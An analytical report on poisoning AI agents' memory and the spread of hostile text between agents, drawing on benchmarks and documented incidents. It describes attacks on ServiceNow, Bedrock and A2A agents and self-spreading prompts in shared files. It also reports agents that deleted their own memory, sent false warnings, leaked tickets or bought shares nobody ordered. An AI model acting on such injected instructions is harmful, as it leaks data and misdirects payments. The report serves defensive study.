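Once hostile text is in memory, its effect depends largely on how the memory system stores and searches its entries. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five open-source memory systems on 155 trajectories, which are long sequences of tasks involving office work, travel, banking and Slack messages. Each task runs in its own session with a fresh context, so the hostile text can influence later tasks only through memory. The researchers added the text once, to a single tool result, and followed it through the remaining sessions.

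The results below are for GPT-5.6 Luna on the 93 trajectories whose tasks all belong to one area. In the optimised attack, a language model rewrote the hostile text to suit each memory system, using a description of the system and feedback from trial runs. The other figures are for the plain attack.

| Memory system | What it stores | In memory after the write | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected (optimised) |
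|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |
| Letta | Memory in several levels | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | A graph of relations | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |

Mem0 and Graphiti reduced the damage at different steps. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session, and in about two-fifths of the runs this step removed all of the hostile text. Graphiti almost always stored the text, but its searches return relations from the graph instead of the original passages. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, the stored passage contained the hostile text word for word, but the relations returned by the search did not include it. This protection seems to be a side effect of designs meant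 to make memory compact and searchable.

The ranking changed somewhat with three other models, but Graphiti always had the fewest affected tasks, and A-MEM and Memora were consistently among the worst. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern with simpler memories. Agents that stored intact pieces of text were the most vulnerable, and those that broke the text into separate facts were the least vulnerable.

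Yang and colleagues also distinguish an original poisoned entry that persists from new entries derived from it. Suppose the supplier-records agent retrieves a false account number, supplies it for a payment and then saves a note that it used this account. The memory now contains the number twice, and the second entry came from the agent's own work. They call this propagation, although here it happens within one agent's memory. In A-MEM, about 40 percent of poisoned retrievals included a derived entry under the plain attack, and 63 percent under the optimised one. Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries with the same content can make a hostile instruction look like established practice.

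Deleting the original entry may therefore not end the attack. Lin and colleagues describe a related study of agents that build new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the performance the agents had lost. Also removing every skill derived from them recovered more, but not all of it.

### How models respond to poisoned memory

When a search returns a poisoned entry, the model can still refuse to act on it. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this step alone, with 104 tasks in which the agent's memory was already poisoned. Each memory contained a rule linking a plausible phrase, such as a mention of the user's standard testing procedure, to a harmful action, such as exposing a secret key. The user's request was harmless but included the phrase. The agents ran in OpenClaw with working tools, so the researchers could see which files and settings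 changed.

| Model | Unsafe outcome | Recognised the risk | Completed the legitimate task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 87.5% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 26.0% | 62.5% | 81.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.6% | 51.9% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.5% | 51.9% | 77.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 39.1% | 26.1% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 43.3% | 46.2% | 72.1% |
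| GLM-5 | 43.5% | 30.4% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 45.2% | 38.5% | 70.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 61.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 59.6% | 19.2% | 47.1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 67.3% | 7.7% | 43.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 resisted best by a wide margin. It also completed the most legitimate tasks, so it did not resist simply by refusing to work. However, it also scored every model, including itself. Li and colleagues chose it as the judge because its judgments were the most stable and the closest to human judgments in a small pilot. It also had a record of what each agent had done to the system, which leaves less room for favouritism than judging only the agent's reply. A second judge from another company would still make the result more convincing.

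In the same models, unsafe outcomes averaged 42 percent with poisoned memory and 9 percent with hostile text in outside content such as emails and web pages. The tasks differ, so the source of the text may not explain the whole gap. But the gap fits Li and colleagues' view that agents examine their own memory less critically than new material from outside.

They also ran eight of the models in HERMES, where the average security score was 50.4 out of 100, close to the 51.8 in OpenClaw. The scores combine four kinds of attack, and the memory tests begin after hostile text has been saved, so the scores don't measure how readily each program saves it. The similar averages are therefore compatible with the large gap that Dash and colleagues found.

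### How realistic are the tests?

In the earliest well-known attack of this kind, *AgentPoison* (Chen and colleagues, 2024), the attacker could write directly to an agent's memory or knowledge base. The researchers placed malicious examples in three agents, which handled driving, question answering and health records. They also computed a trigger, a piece of text that causes the agent to retrieve those examples when a user's instruction contains it. The attack succeeded at least 80 percent of the time on average, although fewer than one entry in a thousand was malicious. The agents' performance on ordinary requests fell by no more than 1 percent.

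The attack can work with a tiny share of poisoned entries because the number of correct entries hardly matters if the trigger leads the search straight to the false ones. It is still harder than that small share suggests, because the attacker needs a way to write to the memory and a way to get the trigger into someone else's request.

Later attacks need less access. Lin and colleagues cite MINJA, in which an attacker poisons a memory just by sending the agent ordinary queries, and eTAMP, in which the attacker changes a web page the agent happens to visit. In the studies by Dash, Pulipaka and Yang, the attackers also control only outside content. Some tests still make the attack easier in other ways. Li and colleagues assume the poisoned memory already exists and the user will say the right phrase. Pulipaka and colleagues let the attacker guess the subject of later requests, which is realistic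 for common tasks such as exporting a file but less so for rare ones.

Many tests also begin with a nearly empty memory, where a false entry competes with few others. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of a fuller memory by giving the agent an average of 48 earlier conversations, about 500 messages in total, before 31 of their trajectories, which contained tasks from all four areas. In every memory system, a smaller share of later tasks was affected than in the same kind of trajectory without this history. The share was 5.3 percent for Memora, 4.7 for A-MEM, 2.6 for Mem0, 1.5 for Graphiti and zero for Letta, which had previously been among the most vulnerable systems.

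The older memories had little effect on whether the agents stored the hostile text. They mainly crowded it out of retrieval, cutting the retrieval rate by more than 30 percentage points in A-MEM and Memora. When those two systems did retrieve the text, it affected the task a little over 10 percent of the time, about as often as it did without the older memories.

A low rate per task can still matter for an agent that performs many tasks. With Memora, the attack affected at least one later task in 45 percent of the trajectories, even with the added history. Without added history, the effect weakened over later sessions in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, it stayed at around 15 percent of tasks.

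The added conversations also had little to do with the tasks. The supplier-records agent's memory would probably contain the supplier's correct account number, so a search could return both numbers and the model would have to choose between them. Gao and colleagues tested cases closer to this, in which each history starts out harmless and the false entry then changes something in it. Without a defence, the agents still gave the attacker's answer in 62.6 percent of cases. Unrelated memories, which make a false entry harder to find, therefore seem to protect an agent more than correct memories that contradict the entry, though neither study compares the two directly.

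A company would learn the most by testing its own agent with a full memory, a document from an outsider and requests that employees really make. The published results suggest that the attack's success rate would be well below the 99.8 percent that Pulipaka and colleagues report for only writing the false entry to memory. No single estimate is possible from these results because the rate depends on the model, the memory system and how closely the false entry matches later requests.

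### Memory that goes wrong without an attacker

An agent's memory can mislead without an attacker or a faulty summary, even when every statement in it is true. In Lin and colleagues' MemForm experiments, agents behaved differently depending on which valid past experiences they kept and the order in which they combined them. If the supplier-records agent keeps its notes on three late deliveries and discards those on forty punctual ones, it may describe a reliable supplier as unreliable.

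A correct memory can also do harm in the wrong situation. Pulipaka and colleagues cite earlier studies in which agents applied stored information to unrelated conversations, or agreed too readily with a user because of what they remembered about that user. For example, an employee might ask the purchasing agent to skip the usual price comparison for one urgent order. If the agent saves this as a general preference, it may skip the comparison for every later order from that employee.

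Such errors are hard to tell apart from an attack. If the supplier-records agent's notes contain a wrong account number, it could have come from a hostile website, a typing error or a faulty summary. An investigator cannot tell which if the entry records only the number.

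## How does poison in one agent reach the others?

A wrong account number in the supplier-records agent's notes does no harm until an agent relies on it. The purchasing agent may use the number within seconds, and may then pass it to the payment agent or save its own copy. Researchers use the term "propagation" for this movement of false or hostile content between agents. Microsoft reports that failures spread as quickly as useful information in its experiments with a marketplace of agents. It concludes that one agent's reliability does not predict how a network of agents will behave.

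### Four routes between agents

Poison spreads most directly through an agent's reply. The supplier-records agent retrieves the false number and includes it in its answer, which enters the purchasing agent's context. A valid signature on the answer does not reveal that the number is false. To detect that, the purchasing agent would have to compare the answer with a source that the supplier-records agent does not control. It could use the accounting database, unless the supplier-records agent also wrote the number there.

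A sub-agent may send a summary of several documents, and an orchestrator may summarise that summary before the next step. The receiver would need the original passage to check that it supports a claim as firmly as the summary suggests. It would also need to know which documents contributed, because a summary of nine reliable records and one hostile web page can read exactly like a summary of ten reliable records.

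Poison can also spread when an agent copies a private note into shared memory. More agents can then read the note, and it looks more official. A rough note that the supplier-records agent kept for itself about a supplier becomes the company's record of that supplier, and the expenses agent can retrieve it without calling the supplier-records agent. Before relying on the entry, the expenses agent would have to find out who wrote it, what source it came from and whether anyone has confirmed it. It would also have to recognise copies, because if three agents read the entry and each saves it again, the store holds four matching entries that all come from the same original note.

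Shared files can carry poison between agents that have no connection to each other. Suppose an employee's assistant with poisoned memory drafts a report, the employee emails it to a colleague at another company, and the colleague's assistant reads it. The sender is a real person with a valid account, so every identity check succeeds. To guard against this, the second assistant would have to distinguish passages a person wrote or approved from those that came from the first assistant's memory. It would also have to treat any instruction in the file as text to report to its user, because only its own user can give it a task.

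### Why a caller accepts the answer

A calling agent usually delegates a question because it lacks the information or tools to answer it. Checking every answer would mean redoing much of the work, which would remove the reason for delegating. The caller may also be unable to check, since a remote agent need not reveal its sources.

Authentication can make this worse if developers treat a known sender as a reliable one. The purchasing agent's developers may have connected the supplier-records agent because it is the company's authority on suppliers, and its past answers were correct. A false number comes from the same sender and in the same format as the correct ones, so nothing about it indicates that the model should check it.

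A caller can also mistake repetition for confirmation. Suppose the purchasing agent asks a second sub-agent for the account number, and that sub-agent reads the same shared memory. The two answers will match, although neither sub-agent has checked the number. If the purchasing agent then saves the number, it becomes part of that agent's own memory. The AgentCanary tests suggested that agents examine their own memory less critically than outside material.

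### Early attacks that copied themselves

The first experiments on spread used hostile instructions that told a model to repeat them. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari showed that such an instruction could pass from one agent to the next through ordinary messages. They also proposed a defence called tagging, in which the program marks each message from another agent so that the receiving model does not mistake it for the user's request. Tagging worked best alongside other safeguards. It identifies the source of a message, not whether the content is true, so it does not protect against a false account number from a genuine sub-agent.

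Men and colleagues, also in 2024, simulated a town of agents with separate memories, in which one agent tried to mislead the others. They found that the poison weakened as it was passed on repeatedly. Agents rarely repeat a message word for word, and a hostile instruction can stop working once it loses a few words. A plain falsehood is more likely to survive retelling, because a paraphrase can change the words around a false account number and leave the digits intact.

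Other researchers have made self-copying attacks work through less direct routes. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes an attack by Cohen and colleagues on email assistants that automatically index incoming messages. The hostile text enters the index with one email, and the assistant later retrieves it while writing another. But when an experiment with coding agents' skill files was extended to social media posts, the attack never got past the first agent.

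### Hostility that survives a summary

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, studied whether a harmful influence can survive a summary that looks harmless. They simulated Reddit discussions in which language-model agents replied in turn to a real political post. They ran each discussion twice, telling the first agent to reply with hostility in one run and constructively in the other. They gave the later agents the same ordinary instructions and used the same random seed for generating text in both runs, so any difference in the later replies should come from the first agent.

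Each condition used 200 posts. Detoxify, an open-source classifier, scored each message's toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for a toxic message. In the main test, the messages formed a chain of four. Each agent read the message before its own and a running summary of the discussion, which the model GPT-4o mini updated after every message.

The summaries scored 0.085 on average after a hostile start and 0.0007 after a neutral one. None reached 0.5, so a monitor with that threshold would have passed them all. But the replies that followed these summaries averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a neutral one. Much of the difference came from a minority of very hostile replies, and the worst 5 percent scored at least 0.93.

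Wang and colleagues call this memory laundering. They measure it with the sub-threshold propagation gap, or SPG. Let *M* be the summary an agent reads, tox(·) the classifier's score and *τ* the threshold:

SPG(*τ*) = E[tox(next reply) | tox(*M*) < *τ*, hostile start] − E[tox(next reply) | tox(*M*) < *τ*, neutral start]

E stands for the average, and the vertical bar limits it to cases that meet the condition written after the bar. The gap is therefore calculated only from replies written after summaries that the monitor would pass. In the main test, the gap was 0.140.

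This figure overstates the effect of the summary, because each agent also read the previous message in full. When the researchers removed that message and left only the summary, the gap fell to 0.097. The average rise in toxicity across all later replies fell much further, from 0.168 to 0.012. Wang and colleagues conclude that most of the open hostility spreads through raw messages, and a hidden remainder through summaries. But the gap of 0.097 is hard to reconcile with the average rise of 0.012. When every summary is below the threshold, the gap excludes none of them, so it should be close to the average rise unless the two averages cover different replies.

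The summariser was instructed to capture the tone of the discussion as well as its key points, which may also have encouraged it to preserve the hostility. A summariser that extracted only facts might have carried less of it forward.

### How the shape of the network matters

Wang and colleagues also varied which agents replied to which. In these tests, every agent could see the whole discussion, and there were no summaries. The table gives the average rise in the toxicity of later replies.

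| Shape of the discussion | Hostile agent replies once | Hostile agent replies repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.268 | not tested |
| Tree, three replies to each message | 0.107 | 0.225 |
| Tree with links between branches | 0.034 | 0.155 |
| Wide tree, five replies to each message | 0.025 | 0.060 |

A hostile message has more effect in a chain, where little else influences what each later agent writes, than in a wide discussion, where it is one message among many civil ones. Summaries showed the same pattern, with a gap of 0.140 in a chain and 0.049 in a tree.

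A lower average doesn't always mean less harm. The tree with three replies to each message contained 40 messages and the chain only four, so the tree produced more hostile text in total. The dilution also depends on other agents writing about the same thing. If the purchasing agent asks five sub-agents for five different facts, four correct answers don't correct a false account number in the fifth.

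### Should cleaning come before summarising?

The main practical advice from Wang and colleagues is to clean hostile text before a model summarises it. Afterwards, they argue, the obvious insults have gone and a classifier can no longer find what remains. They compared several ways of cleaning on GPT-4o mini:

| What the program did | Average rise in later replies | SPG |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.168 | 0.140 |
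| Rewrote toxic summaries | 0.024 | 0.086 |
| Kept toxic messages out of the summary | 0.041 | 0.103 |
| Blanked out toxic messages before storing them | 0.003 | 0.0004 |
| Rewrote toxic messages before storing them | 0.007 | 0.0006 |

Cleaning messages before storage almost eliminated the gap, but rewriting the finished summary did not. Keeping toxic messages out of the summary left most of the gap in place, even though this also happens before summarising. The two methods that worked also cleaned the message that the next agent read directly. They may have worked because they cleaned both the message and the summary, so cleaning before summarising may matter less than it seems.

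Other results further weaken the comparison. The program was supposed to rewrite only summaries that scored above 0.5, and no summary in the uncleaned runs did, so rewriting should have changed nothing. On a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewriting finished summaries reduced the gap from 0.0149 to 0.0027, while a filter that replaced toxic messages with a placeholder before they reached the transcript or the summary only reduced it to 0.0143. This is the opposite of what the advice implies, although the gap on this model was already small.

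Combining methods worked best overall on Llama. Cleaning both messages and summaries reduced the average rise from 0.130 to 0.011, and also training the model to prefer civil replies in hostile discussions reduced it to 0.006.

Inspecting text before summarising it is still sensible, because the original contains its source and any signs a filter can recognise. This helps catch insults and explicit instructions, but not a false account number.

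### Spread without messages between agents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* tests the route through shared files. The researchers simulated groups of people who each had a personal assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not contact one another. They read, wrote and edited files only when their own users asked, and the users exchanged those files during work such as customer support or planning a party.

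The attacker altered one file at the start. An assistant that read it might save the attacker's goal. These goals ranged from a harmless preference for a brand of drink to repeatedly running the attacker's software. The goal spread further only if the assistant wrote it into a new file during a later, unrelated task, and another assistant read that file and saved the goal too. Each transfer counts as one hop, starting with the first assistant to save the goal.

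In the main version of the attack, the poisoned memory also contained an instruction for the assistant to send each new file through a service run by the attacker. The service inserted a fresh copy of the hostile text and returned the file. This repaired the errors that otherwise build up as assistants paraphrase what they read.

The researchers developed the wording on 12 simulated groups and then tested it, unchanged, on 36 new ones with 3 to 12 assistants each. All the assistants ran in OpenClaw, and every assistant in a group used the same model.

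| Model | Assistants that saved the goal | Runs reaching at least one assistant | Runs reaching a fourth hop | Chance of saving the goal after reading an infected file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 100% | 76% | 100% |

Every model was likely to save the goal once it read an infected file. The models differed more in how often they then wrote the goal into new files. Infected assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna or Kimi-K2.6 did so about half as often as the others, so fewer infected files circulated. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, nearly every simulation ended while the attack was still spreading, so the 76 percent understates how far it could have gone.

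Between 96 and 100 percent of infected assistants also sent files to the attacker's service, so the attack leaked documents as it spread, whatever the attacker's goal.

### Larger groups and persistent files

The researchers also ran each model in three larger simulations with 30 assistants, up to 60 time steps and three altered files at the start. The attack reached 60 to 80 percent of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna, 77 to 97 percent with Kimi-K2.6, and 90 to 100 percent with the other two models. Some chains reached eight hops.

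The number of infected assistants grew fairly steadily, by about one every two time steps. An assistant could catch the attack only when its user happened to give it an infected file, so new cases did not each cause several more in quick succession, as they would in an explosive outbreak. An assistant infected early passed the attack to between 1.3 and 2.1 others on average, and an outbreak can grow while this average is above one. The average fell below one as uninfected assistants became scarce.

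Of the infected assistants, 53 percent infected nobody, while the most active fifth caused 69 percent of the transfers. In one run, a single file led directly or indirectly to 22 of 30 infections over 41 time steps. Such a file can reinfect an assistant after someone has cleared its memory, so an effective clean-up must also find these files.

These results show that an attack can spread between agents with no direct connection, but not that an outbreak would occur in a real office. The researchers wrote the users' tasks in advance, and nobody in the simulation reads a file closely and removes a strange passage. A company could stop the main version of the attack by blocking uploads to unknown services. The assistants would then have to copy the hostile text themselves, and the researchers acknowledge that the text degrades with every hop when they do. They argue that the assistant still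 does the copying in the main version, because it writes the goal into the draft before sending it. The assistant does copy the goal, but much of the attack's success over many hops comes from the fresh copy of the hostile text.

The researchers also needed 4,002 trial jobs to find wording that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped a similar search on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when about a fifth of its runs reached a second hop. They expect stronger models to make attacks more expensive without preventing them. These two searches are consistent with that view but are too few to establish it.

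### Preferences carried through shared memory

Shared memory can also spread a preference without an attacker or a false statement. Companies often use an evaluator, a person or program that scores an agent's work, to choose which past answers to keep as examples. If the evaluator favours long answers, the memory fills with long answers, which other agents may imitate.

In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) tested whether biased memories from one agent affect another agent's answers. The first agent wrote four answers to each question, and the program stored the one that a biased evaluator scored highest. A second agent then answered new questions using either these memories or memories chosen by an unbiased evaluator. Liu measured the distance between the scores of the two sets of answers, where zero meant that the biased memories made no difference.

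The distance for a bias towards length averaged 13.18 over three repetitions on DeepSeek V4-Chat. It was zero on the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and on Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Liu ran the Claude test only once. A bias towards answers that cite authorities did not carry over in any of 15 controlled runs. The paper's abstract still gives 11.45 for this bias, but that figure comes from a single earlier run that Liu could not reproduce.

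Summarising the memories reduced the length effect from 13.18 to 2.03, presumably because a summary shortens long answers. A summary can therefore preserve hostility while removing another trait, depending on what the summariser treats as important.

Even the positive result is weak evidence. The biased evaluator's choices averaged 298 words and the unbiased evaluator's 290, so there was very little difference to pass on, and the second agent answered only six questions. The reported distance of 13.18 is also impossible on the 0 to 1 scale Liu defines for evaluator scores, and the paper gives no other unit. The experiment suggests that bias can pass through memory in one older model, but it gives no reason to expect the same in current ones.

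### A simple model of spread

A small calculation helps to show what these experiments would imply for a company's agents. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a falsehood has a chance *p* of surviving each step from one agent to the next. If the steps are independent, its chance of surviving *n* steps is

P(*n*) = *p*^*n*

If each agent passes the falsehood on with probability *p* = 0.8, it survives three steps with probability 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 and ten steps with probability of about 0.11. A long chain therefore offers some protection, because the falsehood stops spreading once one agent drops it.

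Shared memory works differently, because many agents can read the same entry. If *N* agents search the store in each round, each retrieves the false entry with probability *r* and accepts what it retrieves with probability *a*, the expected number affected per round is

*N* × *r* × *a* = 20 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3

The entry also stays in the store, so it can affect more agents in later rounds without any agent passing it on. If nobody removes it and each round is independent, the expected number of agents affected at least once after *k* rounds is 20 × (1 − 0.85^*k*), or about 10 after four rounds and 16 after ten.

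The experiments support some of these assumptions better than others. *Share-Borne AI Virus* fitted a constant chance that an attack would extend by another hop, and found 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.84 for Kimi-K2.6, 0.93 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The illustrative 0.8 falls within this range. But these figures describe the longest chain in a whole simulation, where several files may be spreading the attack at once, so a single transfer would fail more often. They also come from the version with fresh copies. Without fresh copies, the chance should fall at each step as the text degrades, as Men and colleagues found in their simulated town. A falsehood that reads as an ordinary fact could instead become more convincing as agents summarise and copy it.

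Independence is doubtful when the agents share a model, because if one copy accepts a false entry, another copy given similar text will probably accept it too. In the extreme case where all three steps succeed or fail together, the falsehood survives them with probability 0.8 instead of 0.51. In the shared store, the average is still three wrong agents per round, but all 20 could be wrong in 15 percent of rounds and none in the rest, so a company that plans for three wrong answers at a time would be badly prepared.

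The retrieval rate also varies with how closely the false entry matches an agent's task. A false account number for a supplier would affect the agents that pay that supplier and hardly any others. Some agents also matter more than others, since a few widely read files caused most of the spread in the simulated offices. A company could therefore check the entries and files with the most readers first.

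### Where the 87 percent figure comes from

A more alarming, widely circulated claim is that one compromised agent poisoned 87 percent of later decisions within four hours. Stellar Cyber, a security vendor, attributes the figure in *Top Agentic AI Security Threats in Late 2026* to simulations by Galileo, which sells monitoring tools for agents. The page dates the research to December 2026, which is still in the future. Rotalabs dates the simulation to December 2025, but its list of further reading contains no Galileo report. Neither page gives the number of agents, the model or the definition of a poisoned decision alongside the figure.

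Two other articles, CyborgNinja1's *87% Compromised in 4 Hours* and Nino's *AI Agent Memory Poisoning*, instead credit the finding to Obsidian Security and say that Vectra AI cited it.

The closest match from Galileo is *Why Multi-Agent AI Systems Fail and How to Prevent Cascading Errors* (Wells, 2025), an article dated 21 December 2025. It warns that false information can spread through shared memory, but describes no simulation of a compromised agent and no four-hour period. It cites failure rates of 41 to 86.7 percent across 1,642 recorded runs of multi-agent systems. Those failures include ambiguous instructions and poor coordination, so the rates do not measure how far poison spreads from one agent.

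The 86.7 percent may have been rounded to 87 percent and taken on a new meaning as people repeated it. Intelligibberish's *Multi-Agent AI Systems Fail Up to 87% of the Time* (2026) includes both the claim that failure rates reach 87 percent and the claim that 87 percent of decisions were poisoned in four hours. That makes the explanation plausible, but it is still a guess. The poisoning figure can't be used to estimate how quickly poison spreads unless someone publishes the simulation.

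## What has gone wrong so far, and would authentication have stopped it?

A poisoned memory can cost a company money even if it never spreads to other agents. One false account number in an agent's notes can lead to a payment that passes nearly every control a careful company would install. Researchers have also documented failures in real products and live trials, where agents obeyed the wrong person or acted on hostile text. Better authentication would have prevented only some of these failures.

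### A false account number and a valid payment

An attacker sends the company an invoice in the name of its packaging supplier. The PDF says the supplier has changed banks and gives the attacker's account number as the new one. The company never ordered the goods, so nobody pays. But the supplier-records agent reads the invoice to keep its notes current and saves the new number as an ordinary sentence about the supplier. According to ITPro, an attacker could plant fake vendors and fake approval chains in an agent's memory, for example through PDFs with hidden text.

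Three weeks later, an employee asks the purchasing agent to pay a genuine invoice for 4,000 euros. The supplier-records agent retrieves the sentence and reports the attacker's account. The purchasing agent gives the payment agent a token for one payment of up to 4,000 euros to this supplier within ten minutes, and the payment agent sends the money. The controls would respond as follows:

| Control | Does it stop the payment? | Reason |
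|---|---|---|
| Check on the invoice's sender | Only if the attacker forged the address | An attacker who has taken over the supplier's email account sends from the genuine address. |
| Prompt injection filter | Probably not | "We have changed banks" is an ordinary business sentence with no command in it. |
| Mutual TLS | No | Each agent holds the private key for its own name. |
| Signed reply | No | The supplier-records agent really did send this number, and nobody altered it. |
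| Filter on who may read the record | No | The employee and the purchasing agent may both see the supplier's bank details. |
| Typed reply | No | The attacker's account number has the right format and valid check digits. |
| Token limits | No | The amount, supplier and time are all within the limits. |
| Manager's approval | Not by itself | The request shows a familiar supplier and the expected amount. |
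| Trust label | Only if the memory kept it | The agent saved the number without recording that it came from an invoice. |
| Comparison with a separately held number | Yes | The numbers differ, so the program holds the payment. |

Even if a trust label survived, it would only delay the payment until someone confirmed the number by comparing it with another record. Once the false number is in memory under the supplier's name, whether the payment goes through depends on that comparison.

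The other record, such as an accounting database that the supplier-records agent cannot write to, has to be independent of the agent's memory and of the attacker. The company's bank could also check whether the account holder's name matches the supplier's. The genuine invoice may show the correct account number, and a mismatch with the number in memory would be a useful warning, but an attacker who can send one false invoice can send another that matches the false number.

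This check will also hold the payment when a supplier really has changed banks, and a new supplier may have no earlier number to compare.

### ServiceNow and the shared secret

ServiceNow runs a cloud platform that companies use to automate IT support and other office work. On 23 October 2025, the security company AppOmni told ServiceNow about a flaw that let an outsider act as any user through an AI agent.

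ServiceNow had added connections through which outside chatbots and agents could send requests. Each connection accepted a fixed secret that was the same for every customer. If a caller presented the secret and a user's email address, the platform treated the caller's messages as coming from that user. It did not require a password or a second proof, such as a code from an authenticator app.

AppOmni's researcher, Aaron Costello, considered the impersonation alone a fairly small risk. An attacker could message support staff in an administrator's name but could not see the replies. The flaw became serious because ServiceNow also supplied customers with an agent that could create records in any table. Posing as an administrator, Costello told this agent to create a new user and make that user an administrator too. The agent asked for confirmation before each step. Costello could not see the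 questions, so each time he waited eight to ten seconds and sent "Please proceed". He then reset the new user's password and logged in with full control.

In this case, a researcher demonstrated a flaw in a product that companies were using. ServiceNow fixed it within a week. Customers who host the software themselves also received updates, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the entry in a Spanish government vulnerability database. TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* gives the flaw's severity as 9.3 out of 10 and reports that nobody was known to have exploited it at the time.

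Authentication would have stopped this attack. AppOmni says requiring a second proof of identity would have stopped the attacker at the impersonation step. Narrower authority would have limited the damage, and ServiceNow removed the powerful agent as well as replacing the secret. The agent's requests for approval did not help because the attacker approved them.

### A false owner in a live trial

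In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in a live trial. They gave agents persistent memory, email accounts and control of their own virtual computers, and connected them to the chat service Discord. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks using the agents and trying to break them. Each agent had an owner who was responsible for it, but it also dealt with people who had no authority over it.

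One researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that the permanent user ID behind the name was different and refused their requests. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof of identity. At the researcher's request, it deleted the files that held its memory and settings, changed its own name and gave the researcher administrative access.

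Checking the permanent user number in every channel would have prevented this. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting that number in the agent's instructions, but a check in the surrounding program would be safer because hostile text could not override it.

After the two weeks, a researcher used the same impersonation to spread a false accusation. Posing as the owner, she told the agent that a man was planning violence and asked it to warn everyone it could. The agent emailed all its contacts, and several wrote to her within minutes. Authenticating the owner would have stopped the order. Authenticating the sender of the emails would not have helped the recipients, because the false warning came from the agent's real account.

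These case studies show that such failures can happen, but they don't measure how often. Several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, and Shapira and colleagues did not document every unsuccessful attempt.

### Genuine agents that helped an attacker

In an earlier demonstration on ServiceNow, AppOmni caused a leak without impersonating anyone. Costello created a user who could open support tickets but not read other people's. As this user, he opened a ticket and used its description to instruct any agent reading it to copy the text of a confidential ticket into his. He also instructed the agent to look for other agents that could do this if it could not.

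An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent could only read and summarise, so the platform found another that could edit records. The second agent copied the confidential text into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

Every login in this attack was genuine. The agents acted as confused deputies, using the administrator's rights because an administrator had started the session. By default, ServiceNow put agents that served the same chat channel into one team and let them find each other. ServiceNow told AppOmni that it intended this behaviour, and it clarified its documentation. Costello also told reporters that "it's expected behavior" (The Hacker News, 2025).

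AppOmni recommends that companies narrow agents' authority by dividing them into small teams, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot enlist one that edits records, and by requiring a person's approval before an agent changes data or sends email. Approval is more likely to stop this attack than the impersonation attack, because the request goes to a real administrator, who might wonder why categorising one ticket involves editing another.

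On 31 October 2025, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, published a demonstration of how a remote agent can misuse a conversation that a caller has started. A user asked a financial assistant for news about the AI market, and the assistant delegated the question over A2A to a research assistant that the attacker controlled. Before answering, the research assistant asked harmless-looking follow-up questions. The financial assistant's replies revealed its instructions, tools and conversation with the user. In a second test, extra requests from the research assistant led the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not ordered.

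The user would normally have seen only the news summary, though the exchanges were visible in the developers' interface and the logs. Unit 42 calls the technique agent session smuggling and says it had not seen real attackers use it. Unit 42 also stresses that the attack does not depend on a flaw in A2A.

Unit 42 recommends signed Agent Cards because they prevent one agent from posing as another, but it concedes that they do not prevent someone from subverting a trusted agent. In this test, the financial assistant had reached the agent it meant to call. Narrower permissions would have stopped the purchase, because fetching news does not require permission to trade. Unit 42 also recommends that a person confirm each sensitive action in a part of the application that no model controls, such as a push notification. The leak needs a different remedy. The financial assistant would have had much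 less to reveal if it had handled the news request in a fresh context, without the user's portfolio and conversation.

### Memories planted through the user

An attacker can also reach an agent's memory through the agent's legitimate user. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published on 9 October 2025, describes a demonstration with a travel assistant built on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents. At the end of each session, a model summarises the conversation, and the service adds the summary to the system prompt in later sessions.

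The attacker persuades the user to have the assistant read a web page about national parks. Invisible text on the page imitates the markers that enclose the conversation in the summarising model's prompt, so the model treats part of the page as its own instructions and includes the attacker's command in the summary, under an invented heading. Nothing unusual appears in the chat. When the user returns a few days later to book a trip, the assistant makes the booking and also sends the details to the attacker, hidden in a web address it requests.

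Unit 42 ran the test without Bedrock's optional filter against prompt attacks. Amazon replied that turning on the filter gives effective protection, and Unit 42 accepts that Bedrock's built-in protections can stop this particular attack. Authentication would not have stopped it, because the user and the assistant were both genuine. A list of permitted web addresses would probably have blocked the transfer to the attacker, even with the hostile instruction in memory.

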